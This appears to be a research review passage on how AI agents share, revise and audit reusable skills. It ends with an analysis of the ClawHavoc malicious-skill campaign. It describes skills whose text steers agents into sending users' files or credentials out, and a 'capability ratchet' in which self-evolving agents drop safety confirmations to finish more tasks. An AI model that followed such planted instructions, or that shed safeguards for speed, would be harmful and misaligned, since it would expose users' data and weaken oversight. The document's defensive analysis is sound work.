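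The models were also the cheaper versions from each company, and two of the five populations died out before the end. More capable agents, or agents in a town with fewer standard tools, might add more to the shared stock. Starting the same world with only 20 tools would be a good test, because agents would soon run into tasks they could not do.

### Shared code in agent swarms

In Anthropic's experiments, agents built tools and worked on shared code, but they had a definite job to do. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same prompt and access to a shared forum. They built tools for themselves and came to specialise in different kinds of flaws, although nobody had assigned them specialities.

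The swarm running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its flaws were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token. The tools and specialities may have helped the swarm decide where to search, but there is little sign that they made the search more efficient.

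Anthropic also tested agents whose work depended on one another's. Swarms of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which had to be merged into the main version of the game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged only a small share. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of work on shared files.

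Telling agents which teams to form, or making one of them the chief executive, made little difference. The games were bad in every case.

Anthropic measured code sharing by calculating how much of each agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to files where the agent's own share was larger. If an agent wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that works only on files it wrote entirely itself scores zero.

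Agents can build on one another's code and still score zero. If one agent writes a quest module that calls another agent's combat module, neither has edited the other's file, but the quests need the combat code to work. Programmers often divide software this way to avoid conflicting edits. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents may therefore have built on one another's code more than their low scores suggest. To check, researchers would have to count the calls between files with different authors, as Huang and colleagues did for the functions in Voyager's library.

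## Public skill collections: how shared skills are revised and maintained

The agents in TerraLingua and Emergence World added to a shared stock that lasted only as long as each experiment. People and their agents also share skills in public collections, many of them on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The dataset *GitSkills* (July 2026) contains 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories, or project folders. These skills have no central registry, so each repository's owner decides whether to revise them.

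### A common format

Anthropic introduced its skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard on December 18. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires this file to begin with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

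Agents load a skill in stages. Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDF files.

1. At startup, the program puts the name and description of every installed skill into the agent's context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill.
2. When a user asks for help with a PDF form, the agent recognises the PDF skill from its description and reads SKILL.md.
3. SKILL.md points to another file, forms.md, which has the instructions for filling in forms. The agent reads it only for that kind of task.
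4. The agent can run a Python script from the folder to list the form's fields, without reading the code.

An agent with 100 skills of 5,000 tokens each therefore starts with about 10,000 tokens of descriptions rather than 500,000 tokens of instructions. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a skill into several files also improves results. For 82 SkillsBench tasks, they prepared two versions of each skill with the same content, one in a single long file and the other in a short file that points to others. Out of 410 runs, agents passed 17 more with the split version, a gain of about four percentage points. Splitting helped less when success depended on exact output formats or numerical thresholds, perhaps because an agent can miss a detail in a file it never opens.

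A common format lets an agent use skills published by another agent's owner, because any program that can read a skill's description, load its instructions and run its scripts can use it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*, OpenAI had already adopted skills by the time Anthropic published the standard. But a skill may still require software the other agent lacks, and *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) warns that settings specific to one product may not carry over to another. In *Agent Skills*, the software developer Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified".

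The format's most important omission for layering is a field for listing the other skills that a skill needs. An author can write "use the chart skill first" in the instructions, but a program that installs the skill has no standard way to detect this dependency and fetch the chart skill too. Version numbers are optional, and the specification's example puts them in a field called metadata. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports that each optional field appears in only 3% to 16% of skills. Jiang and colleagues' advice to tie each user of a skill to a fixed version is therefore hard to follow with most public skills.

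### Copies that do not update

Public collections have grown quickly. Public skills were estimated to number just over 280,000 in late February 2026. On June 6, SkillsMP, a website that indexes skills on GitHub, listed 1,640,440. But file counts overstate the number of different skills. About half the files in *GitSkills* are exact copies of other files, and only 1,877,981 have distinct contents.

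Developers copy skills because they have no package manager for them, a program that installs software along with whatever it needs and later updates it. If 50 projects copy a skill and its owner then corrects a wrong command, each copy keeps the mistake until somebody replaces it. If the projects edit their copies, the skill splits into many versions, and an improvement to one does not reach the others.

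The number of copies is also poor evidence of reuse, because an agent may never load an installed skill. A few repositories can dominate the totals, too. In the dataset for *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), which excludes exact copies, one repository supplied 17,284 skills (12.9% of the total), while 47.0% of repositories supplied just one each.

### What owners revise

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined how skills on GitHub change. The researchers searched 196,970 repositories that had some recent activity and at least a few stars from users, and found 296,051 likely skill files. They kept only files with more than three commits (saved changes), which left 84,200 skills from 7,776 repositories, with 750,898 commits up to April 2026. This filter gave them enough history to study, but it removed most of the skills, including those their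 owners had rarely changed.

Even in this group, owners changed 58.5% of skills fewer than five times after creating them, and only 4% more than 20 times. The heavily revised skills mostly came with scripts, documents or files for a particular project, which have to change when the project does. In 83.1% of cases, the next change came within a week. Huang, Cao and colleagues suggest that owners adjust a skill soon after first using it and then leave it alone. However, the format was only about six months old when the study ended, so there had been little time for long gaps between changes.

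The team looked more closely at 5,628 frequently revised skills from the more popular repositories. They used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label which part of the skill each change affected, how the owner changed that part and why.

- What: 40.0% of changes affected the workflow, the part of a skill that covers how to do the task.
- How: owners mostly added or refined details. They shortened or removed material in 13.1% of changes and reorganised it in only 2.4%.
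- Why: 50.4% of changes improved a skill that already worked. For example, the owner of a design skill added words about visualization to its description so that agents would load it for such requests.

Public skills therefore seem to get very little of the reorganising that kept SpeedRunner's library small in Crafter. Owners usually revise each skill separately, and the category for integrating workflows made up 0.07% of changes.

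Many skills also give little help when something goes wrong. Only 35.2% of the 84,200 skills include steps for checking results, and 49.6% include instructions for recovering from a failure. Among the frequently revised skills, checking steps accounted for 4.7% of changes and recovery instructions for 7.1%, partly because many skills have no such steps to revise. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, weaker models did worse with skills that lacked these steps, so a public skill could work well for its author and badly for someone using a weaker model.

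Changes meant to improve security rarely had a visible effect. Huang, Cao and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 such changes and counted the serious risks each reported.

| Scanner | Fewer risks | No change | More risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

The number of risks found by Cisco's scanner rose almost as often as it fell. The changes may still have worked, because a scanner may not recognise a useful fix, such as an instruction to ask the user before deleting files. But owners evidently can't rely on these scanners to confirm that a skill has become safer.

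The percentages for rare kinds of change are less reliable than those for common kinds. The model labelled 1,156 changes as security improvements, but the researchers rejected 280 of them after checking by hand. In a separate check of 404 commits, the model's labels for the reason for a change matched human labels 84.0% of the time, but those commits came from only 27 skills.

### Authors and links between skills

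Nobody seems to have established how many public skills were written by agents. A commit may carry a person's name even if an agent produced every word. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to turn successful work into a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. The size of one repository, which has 17,284 distinct skills, suggests automated writing, though its owner may have gathered them from elsewhere. Huang, Cao and colleagues do not separate people's revisions from agents', so their study cannot show how well agents would maintain a collection without people.

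They also do not count how often one skill relies on another. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examines this with dependency graphs, which map what each skill needs, for 1,434,046 public skills. The dataset keeps identical files that appear under different names or in different places, because the same reference can lead to different skills depending on what else is stored alongside the file. Such links are evidence that skills build on other skills, but nobody seems to know how often agents follow the links, or what would fail without them, across public collections as a whole.

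### SkillClaw: one shared set for many users

When a public skill is corrected, existing copies change only if somebody installs the correction. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one set of skills for many users and revises it automatically in a daily cycle, using records of what all the users' agents did.

1. During the day, agents work for their own users without contacting one another. The system records each session in full, including actions and error messages. The final answer alone might not reveal that the agent had first called a tool with its inputs in the wrong format.
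2. The system pools the records and groups them by skill. The group for skill s is G(s) = {τᵢ : s ∈ Kᵢ}, where τᵢ is the record of session i and Kᵢ is the set of skills that the agent used in it. Sessions without any skill form a separate group.
3. An agent called the evolver reads the successes and failures in each group. It can revise the skill, create a new one or make no change. Its prompt favours small edits and includes a warning not to rewrite a correct skill just because an agent ignored it.
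4. At night, the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day. A model compares the results, and the system accepts the new version only if it did better.
5. Every agent receives the accepted skills the next day.

One example is a skill for finding a user's outstanding tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Without it, the agent read every message and used trial and error to find the right port, a number a program needs to reach the service. The revised skill gives the correct port and instructs the agent to skim previews before opening the relevant messages. Other users' agents can then skip the trial and error.

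Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days on tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 long tasks for agents. The model Qwen3-Max ran the users' agents, the evolver and the nightly check. The table shows average scores in the four categories they report and the number of nights on which the system accepted new text.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Nights with new text accepted | Points gained after a night without new text |
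|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 1 of 5 | 4.55 |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Safety | 24.00% | 32.00% | 3 of 5 | 8.00 |

The average gain was about 9 points, but roughly a third of it came without any change to the skills. On the third night for search and the fourth night for safety, the system only retested the existing skills, got a higher score and carried that score forward. The three safety revisions it accepted left the score at 24.00%. Ma and colleagues credit both increases to improved skills, but random variation between runs seems a better explanation.

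Keeping only the best result can make random variation look like progress. If an unchanged set of skills scores 24%, 22%, 28%, 25% and 32% on five nights, its best score so far rises from 24% to 28% and then to 32%. A worse skill can also win the nightly check by luck, so the shared set can get worse. Ma and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the system accepts only improvements, but this assumes that the check is always right.

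The experiment also doesn't show that the skills would help with new tasks, because the benchmark supplied the tasks for both learning and scoring. The accepted skill for social interaction is named 03_task6 and covers how to write a board-level summary from several departments' Slack messages. Such a specific skill may not carry over to other tasks, a problem that Lei and colleagues found in SkillEvolBench. Ma and colleagues also did not test eight users who each revised their own skills, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of pooling.

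A smaller test gives clearer evidence of what revision can fix. After one round of revision, the average score on three custom requests rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as the file's location or format. The score for picking out deadlines, which takes more judgment, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

At least one SkillClaw skill, for saving code when a login fails, passed the nightly check in three successive versions. The accepted changes show no sign of skills being built on other skills, since each appears to work separately. Mistakes and malicious changes that pass the check spread through the shared set as quickly as corrections.

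### Choosing among thousands of skills

A larger collection is more likely to contain the right skill, but it also contains more unsuitable skills that look right. Chen and colleagues cite research that attributes some failures with large libraries to agents choosing the wrong skill, as well as to the space that descriptions take up. Agents rely heavily on descriptions to choose skills, yet 28.9% of the skills in the GitHub study lack any statement of when to use them. The standard gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, and it could fit dozens of skills.

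Names can conflict too. The standard requires a skill's name to match its folder, but it has no rule against two authors using the same name. *One Skill Too Many* (2026), a study of conflicts between installed skills, cites a bug report that a user's personal skill could silently replace an automatically generated one with the same name.

Loading every skill description is impractical for a very large collection. At 100 tokens each, 200,000 descriptions would take up 20 million tokens. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentSkillOS to narrow the search. It indexes skills in a capability tree, where broad categories split into narrower ones, down to individual skills.

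The designers fixed the five top-level categories: content creation, data processing, software development, automation and domain-specific skills. Below that level, a language model reads the names and descriptions of the skills in a category, proposes groups and assigns each skill to one. It keeps splitting any group that is too large. For the largest collection, the designers aimed for about 12 groups per split and a limit of 18 skills per group.

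If the tree holds 10,000 skills and every split is even, the top categories have 2,000 skills each, the next groups about 167, and the last groups about 14. To reach one skill, the model compares 5 categories, then 12 groups, then 12 smaller groups, and finally 14 skills, for a total of 43 short descriptions instead of 10,000. In practice, the model can follow several branches at once, which uses more tokens but may find useful skills in unexpected places. It then removes duplicates and keeps at most eight skills.

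AgentSkillOS also plans how the chosen skills will work together. For a presentation on quantum computing, it can use one skill to generate illustrations and another to make the slides. A model divides the task into parts and draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each skill to any skill that needs its output. Each skill gets a layer number higher than that of every skill it depends on. The illustrations are in layer 1 and the slides in layer 2, so the agent makes the illustrations first. A skill that writes speaker notes from the user's outline could also go in layer 1 and run at the same time as the illustration skill.

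These layers belong to a plan for one task. A plan for a presentation without pictures would leave out the illustration skill, so the slide skill doesn't always depend on it. But AgentSkillOS also stores its plans and, with the user's consent, can apply one to a similar task later. A stored plan that combines several skills is itself a reusable item built on others, so lasting layers could form this way.

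Li, Mu and colleagues tested the system on 30 tasks, such as making a video or a web page. A model compared the results in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers turned its choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that system i beats system j as e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ), where a higher β means a stronger system. They rescaled the ratings so that the best system in each comparison got 100 and the worst got 0.

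| Skills available | AgentSkillOS, planning for quality | Claude Code with all the skills | Claude Code without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 24.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 48.1 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 100 | 17.2 | 0 |

AgentSkillOS won clearly at every size, but the rescaled scores don't show whether its results got better or worse as the collection grew. It also did better than Claude Code when Claude Code received exactly the skills each task needed. Li, Mu and colleagues conclude that the plan matters as well as the choice of skills. However, AgentSkillOS used Claude Opus 4.5 to search and plan and Sonnet 4.5 to carry out the plan, while the Claude Code versions used only Sonnet 4.5. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using a stronger model to plan. Giving Claude Code a plain written plan from Opus 4.5 would help separate the effects.

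### Tracking origins and versions

A capability tree helps an agent find a skill, but it doesn't record where the skill came from or what a revision might break. *SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information in a graph that links each skill to its sources, earlier versions, test records and the other skills it needs. In the Minecraft example, someone changing the plank skill could look up the table and pickaxe skills that call it. If the change was needed because of an error in a source document, they could also find the other skills made from that document.

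To revise a skill, SkillWiki saves a snapshot, lists the differences, reviews them and releases a new version instead of overwriting the old one, so users can go back to it. A skill moves through eight states: raw experience, candidate, draft, verified, released, degraded, deprecated and archived. Agents do this work by default, but people can step in at any point, and their decisions take priority.

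The evidence for SkillWiki is still thin. Huang, Ding and colleagues gave it 125 source items, such as documents, scripts and records of agents' work, and it turned 99 of them into skills. Every candidate skill entered the managed collection, so the test does not show whether the review can reject a bad one. They followed one skill through all eight states, but did not test whether agents did better on later tasks or whether the system works with tens of thousands of skills.

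### Planned and unplanned order

Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes a collection of 87 skills at the internet company Yahoo in which people planned the links between skills. Each skill declares how it relates to others, including where an agent should go next. In a survey of 67 engineers, respondents reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey covers the whole system, so it does not measure how much the links contributed.

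In public collections, people designed the file format and the order in which agents load a skill's parts. People also chose the top categories in AgentSkillOS and the rule for accepting a revision in SkillClaw. Models filled in much of the rest, such as the smaller categories and the wording of SkillClaw's revisions. Developers decided separately, without an overall plan, which public skills to copy and which of their copies to keep revising.

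When more than 10,000 skills are available, AgentSkillOS puts only the most-installed ones in its tree, plus any the user adds. The rest go into a separate index, from which the system suggests skills whose descriptions resemble the task. Early skills may therefore keep their lead in installs even when newer ones are better. A registry could test this by showing different users the same skills in different orders and comparing how often they install each one.

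## ClawHavoc: when a shared skill is malicious or faulty

Install and download counts are a risky guide to a public skill because people can fake them. According to Jiang and colleagues, the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, had nine security flaws and about 4,000 fake downloads. In early 2026, attackers also used ClawHub to distribute hundreds of skills that stole from the people who installed them. The security company that exposed the attack named it ClawHavoc.

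### What happened on ClawHub

ClawHub supplies skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers (The Hacker News, 2026). Users typically let OpenClaw run commands, read files and use their online accounts. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub with almost no security review.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy's emergency response team (Antiy CERT), dates the first malicious skill to January 27, 2026. On January 31, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from one account. Koi Security (2026) disclosed the attack the next day. Its researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent had audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign.

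Most of the malicious skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Their instructions told users to install an extra program first, and that program stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data.

By February 5, Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, including packages that ClawHub had already removed. Two accounts had uploaded 90% of the 1,184 packages. By February 16, Koi Security had found 824 malicious skills in its own scans, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

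Nobody seems to have established how many people lost data or money. Sixty of the packages had 14,285 downloads between them, but one person may have downloaded several, and a download does not show that the user followed the instructions. Jiang and colleagues mention over 135,000 OpenClaw installations in 82 countries that were exposed to the internet, but these are only possible targets.

On February 3, OpenClaw's community announced that it had removed the malicious skills by hand, but the 60 packages were still available two days later. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a reporting system that hides any skill reported by at least three users. The system works quickly, but anyone with three accounts could use it to hide a good skill. OpenClaw later announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would scan every skill on ClawHub.

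Removing or correcting a shared skill does not change copies that people have already installed, so Antiy CERT advised users to check their recent downloads, delete any malicious skills and change their passwords.

### Instructions as well as code

Like a skill, an ordinary software package can contain malicious code that runs with its user's full permissions, and attackers have long targeted public package collections. But a skill also contains text that an agent reads and follows. According to Jiang and colleagues, 91% of the malicious skills included text meant to manipulate the agent as well as the user.

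Suppose a skill for summarising spreadsheets includes a sentence telling the agent to send a copy of each file to an outside address. A search for malicious code would find nothing. The agent already has permission to read the files and send messages, so the skill doesn't have to break into anything. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says this risk arises because a skill's logic isn't isolated from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can act through accounts the user has already logged in to.

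Each of the four parts in Jiang and colleagues' definition of a skill gives an attacker an opportunity:

- The interface can have a name that resembles a trusted skill's, or a misleading description.
- The applicability condition can be so broad that the agent loads the skill for almost any task.
- The policy can contain harmful code or harmful instructions.
- The termination condition can end the skill early to avoid leaving a record, or keep it running in the background.

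Traditional malware scanners mainly cover the code in the policy. They may classify a harmful instruction as safe because it is only text.

Jiang and colleagues propose four levels of trust. At the lowest level, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it reads the instructions. At the third, it can act on them, but only with the user's approval for each action or inside a restricted environment. At the fourth, it can act without asking. The second level is safe only if the surrounding program blocks the agent's tools while it reads. Unlike a programmer, who can read the source code of a malicious package without running it, an agent that reads a malicious skill may start following it.

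A harmless skill can also become dangerous after it passes an audit, even if its file doesn't change. For example, the skill may send the agent to a web page that someone later fills with harmful instructions.

### How one fault spreads through layers

Koi Security reported that users installed the malicious skills directly. In a layered library, a fault can also reach users through other skills that depend on the faulty one. In the five-skill example, if each skill is independently sound with probability 0.95, the iron-mining skill E is reliable with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. The table lists this probability for every skill.

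| Skill | Skills that must be sound | Probability that all are sound | Other skills that a fault in this one reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gathers wood | A | 0.95 | 4 |
| B, makes planks | A, B | 0.90 | 3 |
| C, makes a table | A, B, C | 0.86 | 2 |
| D, makes a pickaxe | A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 1 |
| E, mines iron | A, B, C, D, E | 0.77 | 0 |

On average, 0.70 skills out of the five are unreliable. If none of them called another, the average would be 0.25, so the dependencies nearly triple the number of unreliable skills for the same rate of faults.

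Checking the lowest skill, A, first is most useful. If an audit raises A's probability of being sound from 0.95 to 0.99, the average number of reliable skills rises by 0.18. The same audit of E would add only 0.03, because no other skill depends on E. For E to be reliable 95% of the time, each of the five skills has to be sound about 99% of the time.

These figures can overstate the damage because they are calculated as if every fault makes the task fail. The bug in Voyager's plank skill mattered only when the agent had no logs, and an agent may notice that a skill has failed and find another way to do the task.

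A malicious skill can be harder to notice than a faulty one because it may do its job correctly. Koi Security found two skills that appeared to perform the market searches they advertised while also giving an attacker access to the user's computer. If A were such a skill, B, C, D and E could pass their tests, and each successful run of E would also run the harmful code. Removing A would make all four fail, so a removal test would show only that A was important.

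Faults can also spread by imitation. Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent could use a malicious public skill as a template for its own skills. Deleting the original would not remove the skills based on it, and a map of which skills call which would not show the connection.

### The capability ratchet

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that danger can build up in a library even without an attacker. They survey agents that use feedback to change their own models, memories or tools without a person approving each step. In their view, the tool libraries of such agents gain abilities and almost never give them up, which they call a "capability ratchet". The cultural ratchet helps a group keep its improvements, but this one would also make it keep dangerous tools. The argument has five steps:

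1. Agents write unsafe tools or adopt them from outside.
2. The system keeps tools that help agents complete tasks, even if the tools are unsafe.
3. Safety checks slow agents down and block some actions, so a system that rewards only success and speed tends to drop them.
4. Harmless tools combine into harmful ones.
5. Nothing rewards the system for giving up an ability, so the unsafe tools and combinations remain.

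The first step has the most direct experimental support. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. Agents also failed to reject malicious outside tools in about 93% of cases. These rates come from older models and may be different now. Reuse can also make an ordinary tool unsafe. A tool that uploads and shares files may be fine for a public brochure but expose private data when used on medical records.

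The third step is mostly inferred. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that safety training can lower a model's reasoning performance, and that safety-related memories can fade as an agent stores more records of completed tasks. Both findings make the step plausible, but neither measures how often safety checks disappear from a tool library.

The third step depends on how the designers measure success. Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks when a tool asks for confirmation before deleting files, and 920 when it doesn't. Without the confirmation, the agent also destroys one important folder. The system will remove the confirmation if it counts the lost folder as one failed task, but keep it if it counts the folder as 50. Lin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do not explicitly reward safety.

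They also calculate that a 1% loss of safety in each generation would compound to about 40% after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The arithmetic is right, but they assume that every generation loses safety and none regains it, which is what they need to show.

### When harmless tools combine

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose one useful tool reads files and another sends emails. An agent with both can email private files to a stranger, which it could not do with either tool alone.

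Lin and colleagues support this step with ToolEmu, a test by Ruan and colleagues in which even the safest agents produced potentially severe failures 23.9% of the time. The result is evidence that agents can do harm with ordinary tools. It does not show how often new dangers appear as a library grows, which would require testing the same agents with smaller and larger libraries.

Testing every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical. Ten tools form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Layers make the problem harder to see, because a stored skill called "send weekly report" may hide that it both reads files and sends emails.

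But designers may not have to test each combination. A rule that stops an agent from sending anything outside after it has read private files would cover every pair of tools that could leak them. Jiang and colleagues recommend tracking the flow of data for a related reason, to stop harmful text on a web page from making an agent misuse a sound skill. A rule against sending data outside would also block some legitimate work, so a system that rewards only completed tasks might drop it too.

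### Libraries that remove skills

Some systems do grow steadily. Lin and colleagues examined OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, and found that neither lets learned skills expire or supports withdrawing them. But these are design choices, and other libraries do shrink. TroVE deleted rarely used functions from its toolbox, SpeedRunner rewrote and deleted functions as it played, and ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills. Jiang and colleagues include retirement as a normal part of a skill's life.

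A smaller library does not necessarily have fewer abilities. SpeedRunner, for example, could add an ability to an old function. TroVE's rule kept any function with enough uses, so it would have kept a dangerous tool that agents used often.

ClawHub's removals are the clearest exception to the ratchet, because people removed skills for being harmful, not for being useless. Libraries therefore do sometimes give up abilities, although the marketplace still grew almost fourfold in about two weeks. It seems that deleting tools that agents rarely use will not remove dangerous tools that they use often, so a library needs a separate safety rule for those.

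A direct test would start two identical libraries on the same tasks, delete rarely used tools from one and unsafe tools from the other, and count the dangerous abilities left in each. It would also show how many fewer tasks agents completed with the second library.

### How many public skills are harmful

Estimates of the share of public skills that are harmful range from well under 1% to more than a third, largely because researchers counted different things. The table includes figures from the security company Snyk, as cited by Jiang and colleagues, and a figure from Liu and colleagues, as cited by Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *SKILLLITE*, a paper on detecting malicious skills.

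| Audit | Skills examined | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, February 16 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | About 8% |
| Snyk | Published skills on ClawHub | Skills with at least one security flaw | 36.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Skills that exposed passwords or keys | 7.1% |
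| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from public registries | Skills whose behaviour confirmed that they were malicious | 0.16% |

Jiang and colleagues later call the 36.8% figure a rate of malicious skills, but it counts skills with flaws, which can be honest mistakes. A carelessly written skill that exposes a password can do as much harm as a malicious one.

Other estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that are malicious are higher than Koi Security's. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's figure of about 17%, which is based on skills from the first few weeks. Ou and colleagues cite Cisco's statement that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the marketplace. That would mean about 4,000 skills in total, but Koi Security counted more than 10,700 when it reported 824 malicious ones.

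Liu and colleagues found a much lower rate, probably because they looked beyond ClawHub and required confirmation from a skill's behaviour. In February 2026, ClawHub was a new marketplace under attack, so its rates should not be applied to public skills in general.

### How well audits find them

Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite to detect malicious skills using small language models that can run on a user's own computer. Small models often miss harmful behaviour when the evidence is spread across several files, so SkillLite divides the work.

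1. Ordinary programs search all the files for sensitive actions, such as reading passwords or contacting another computer.
2. The small model reads SKILL.md and works out what the skill is for and what it should need to do.
3. The system combines the sensitive actions with the surrounding code or text and the skill's stated purpose.
4. The model judges whether the skill's purpose explains those actions. Network access makes sense for a skill that publishes websites, but needs more explanation in one that formats documents.

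The team measured the results with an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) and recall R (the share of malicious skills that the audit flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SkillLite scored 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks, but 0.807 on a third made up of malicious skills from real collections. If precision and recall were equal on the third, the audit would miss about one in five malicious skills, and about one in five of its warnings would be wrong. The audit took 19 to 29 seconds per skill. In all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the small models scored higher with SkillLite's extra steps than without them.

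Even a good audit can produce mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose an audit catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows the results for 100,000 skills.

| Share that is malicious | Malicious skills flagged | Other skills flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, close to ClawHub in early February | 10,800 | 4,400 | 71% |
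| 0.16%, as in Liu and colleagues' collection | 144 | 4,992 | 3% |

In the second case, maintainers would have to check about 36 flagged skills to find one that is malicious. They might start ignoring the warnings, or automatically block thousands of useful skills.

SkillLite checks a skill before anyone runs it, and Ou and colleagues exclude behaviour that appears only at run time. SkillLite could therefore approve a skill that later reads harmful instructions on a web page. It also checks each skill separately, so it could approve a file reader and an email sender without checking what an agent might do with both.

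Some auditing tools are skills too. Jiang and colleagues describe one, Agent Skills Guard, whose developers reported no false alarms on legitimate skills in a test of 39 cases. Four were harmful samples that VirusTotal had labelled benign. The test is too small to show how well the tool would work on a whole marketplace. Users also have to choose auditing skills carefully, because Koi Security later found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub.

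An audit only helps if new skills have to go through it. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, which by default does not scan skills that its own agent writes. All 40 left something harmful in the agent's stored skills or memory, in each of three attempts. This is not very surprising without a scan, and it does not mean that all 40 would have harmed a user. When the attacks did go through the scanner, it blocked one of 40 according to the paper's detailed results but five of eight according to its conclusion, so its true detection rate is unclear. OpenClaw, by contrast, scans every new skill, whether a person or an agent wrote it.
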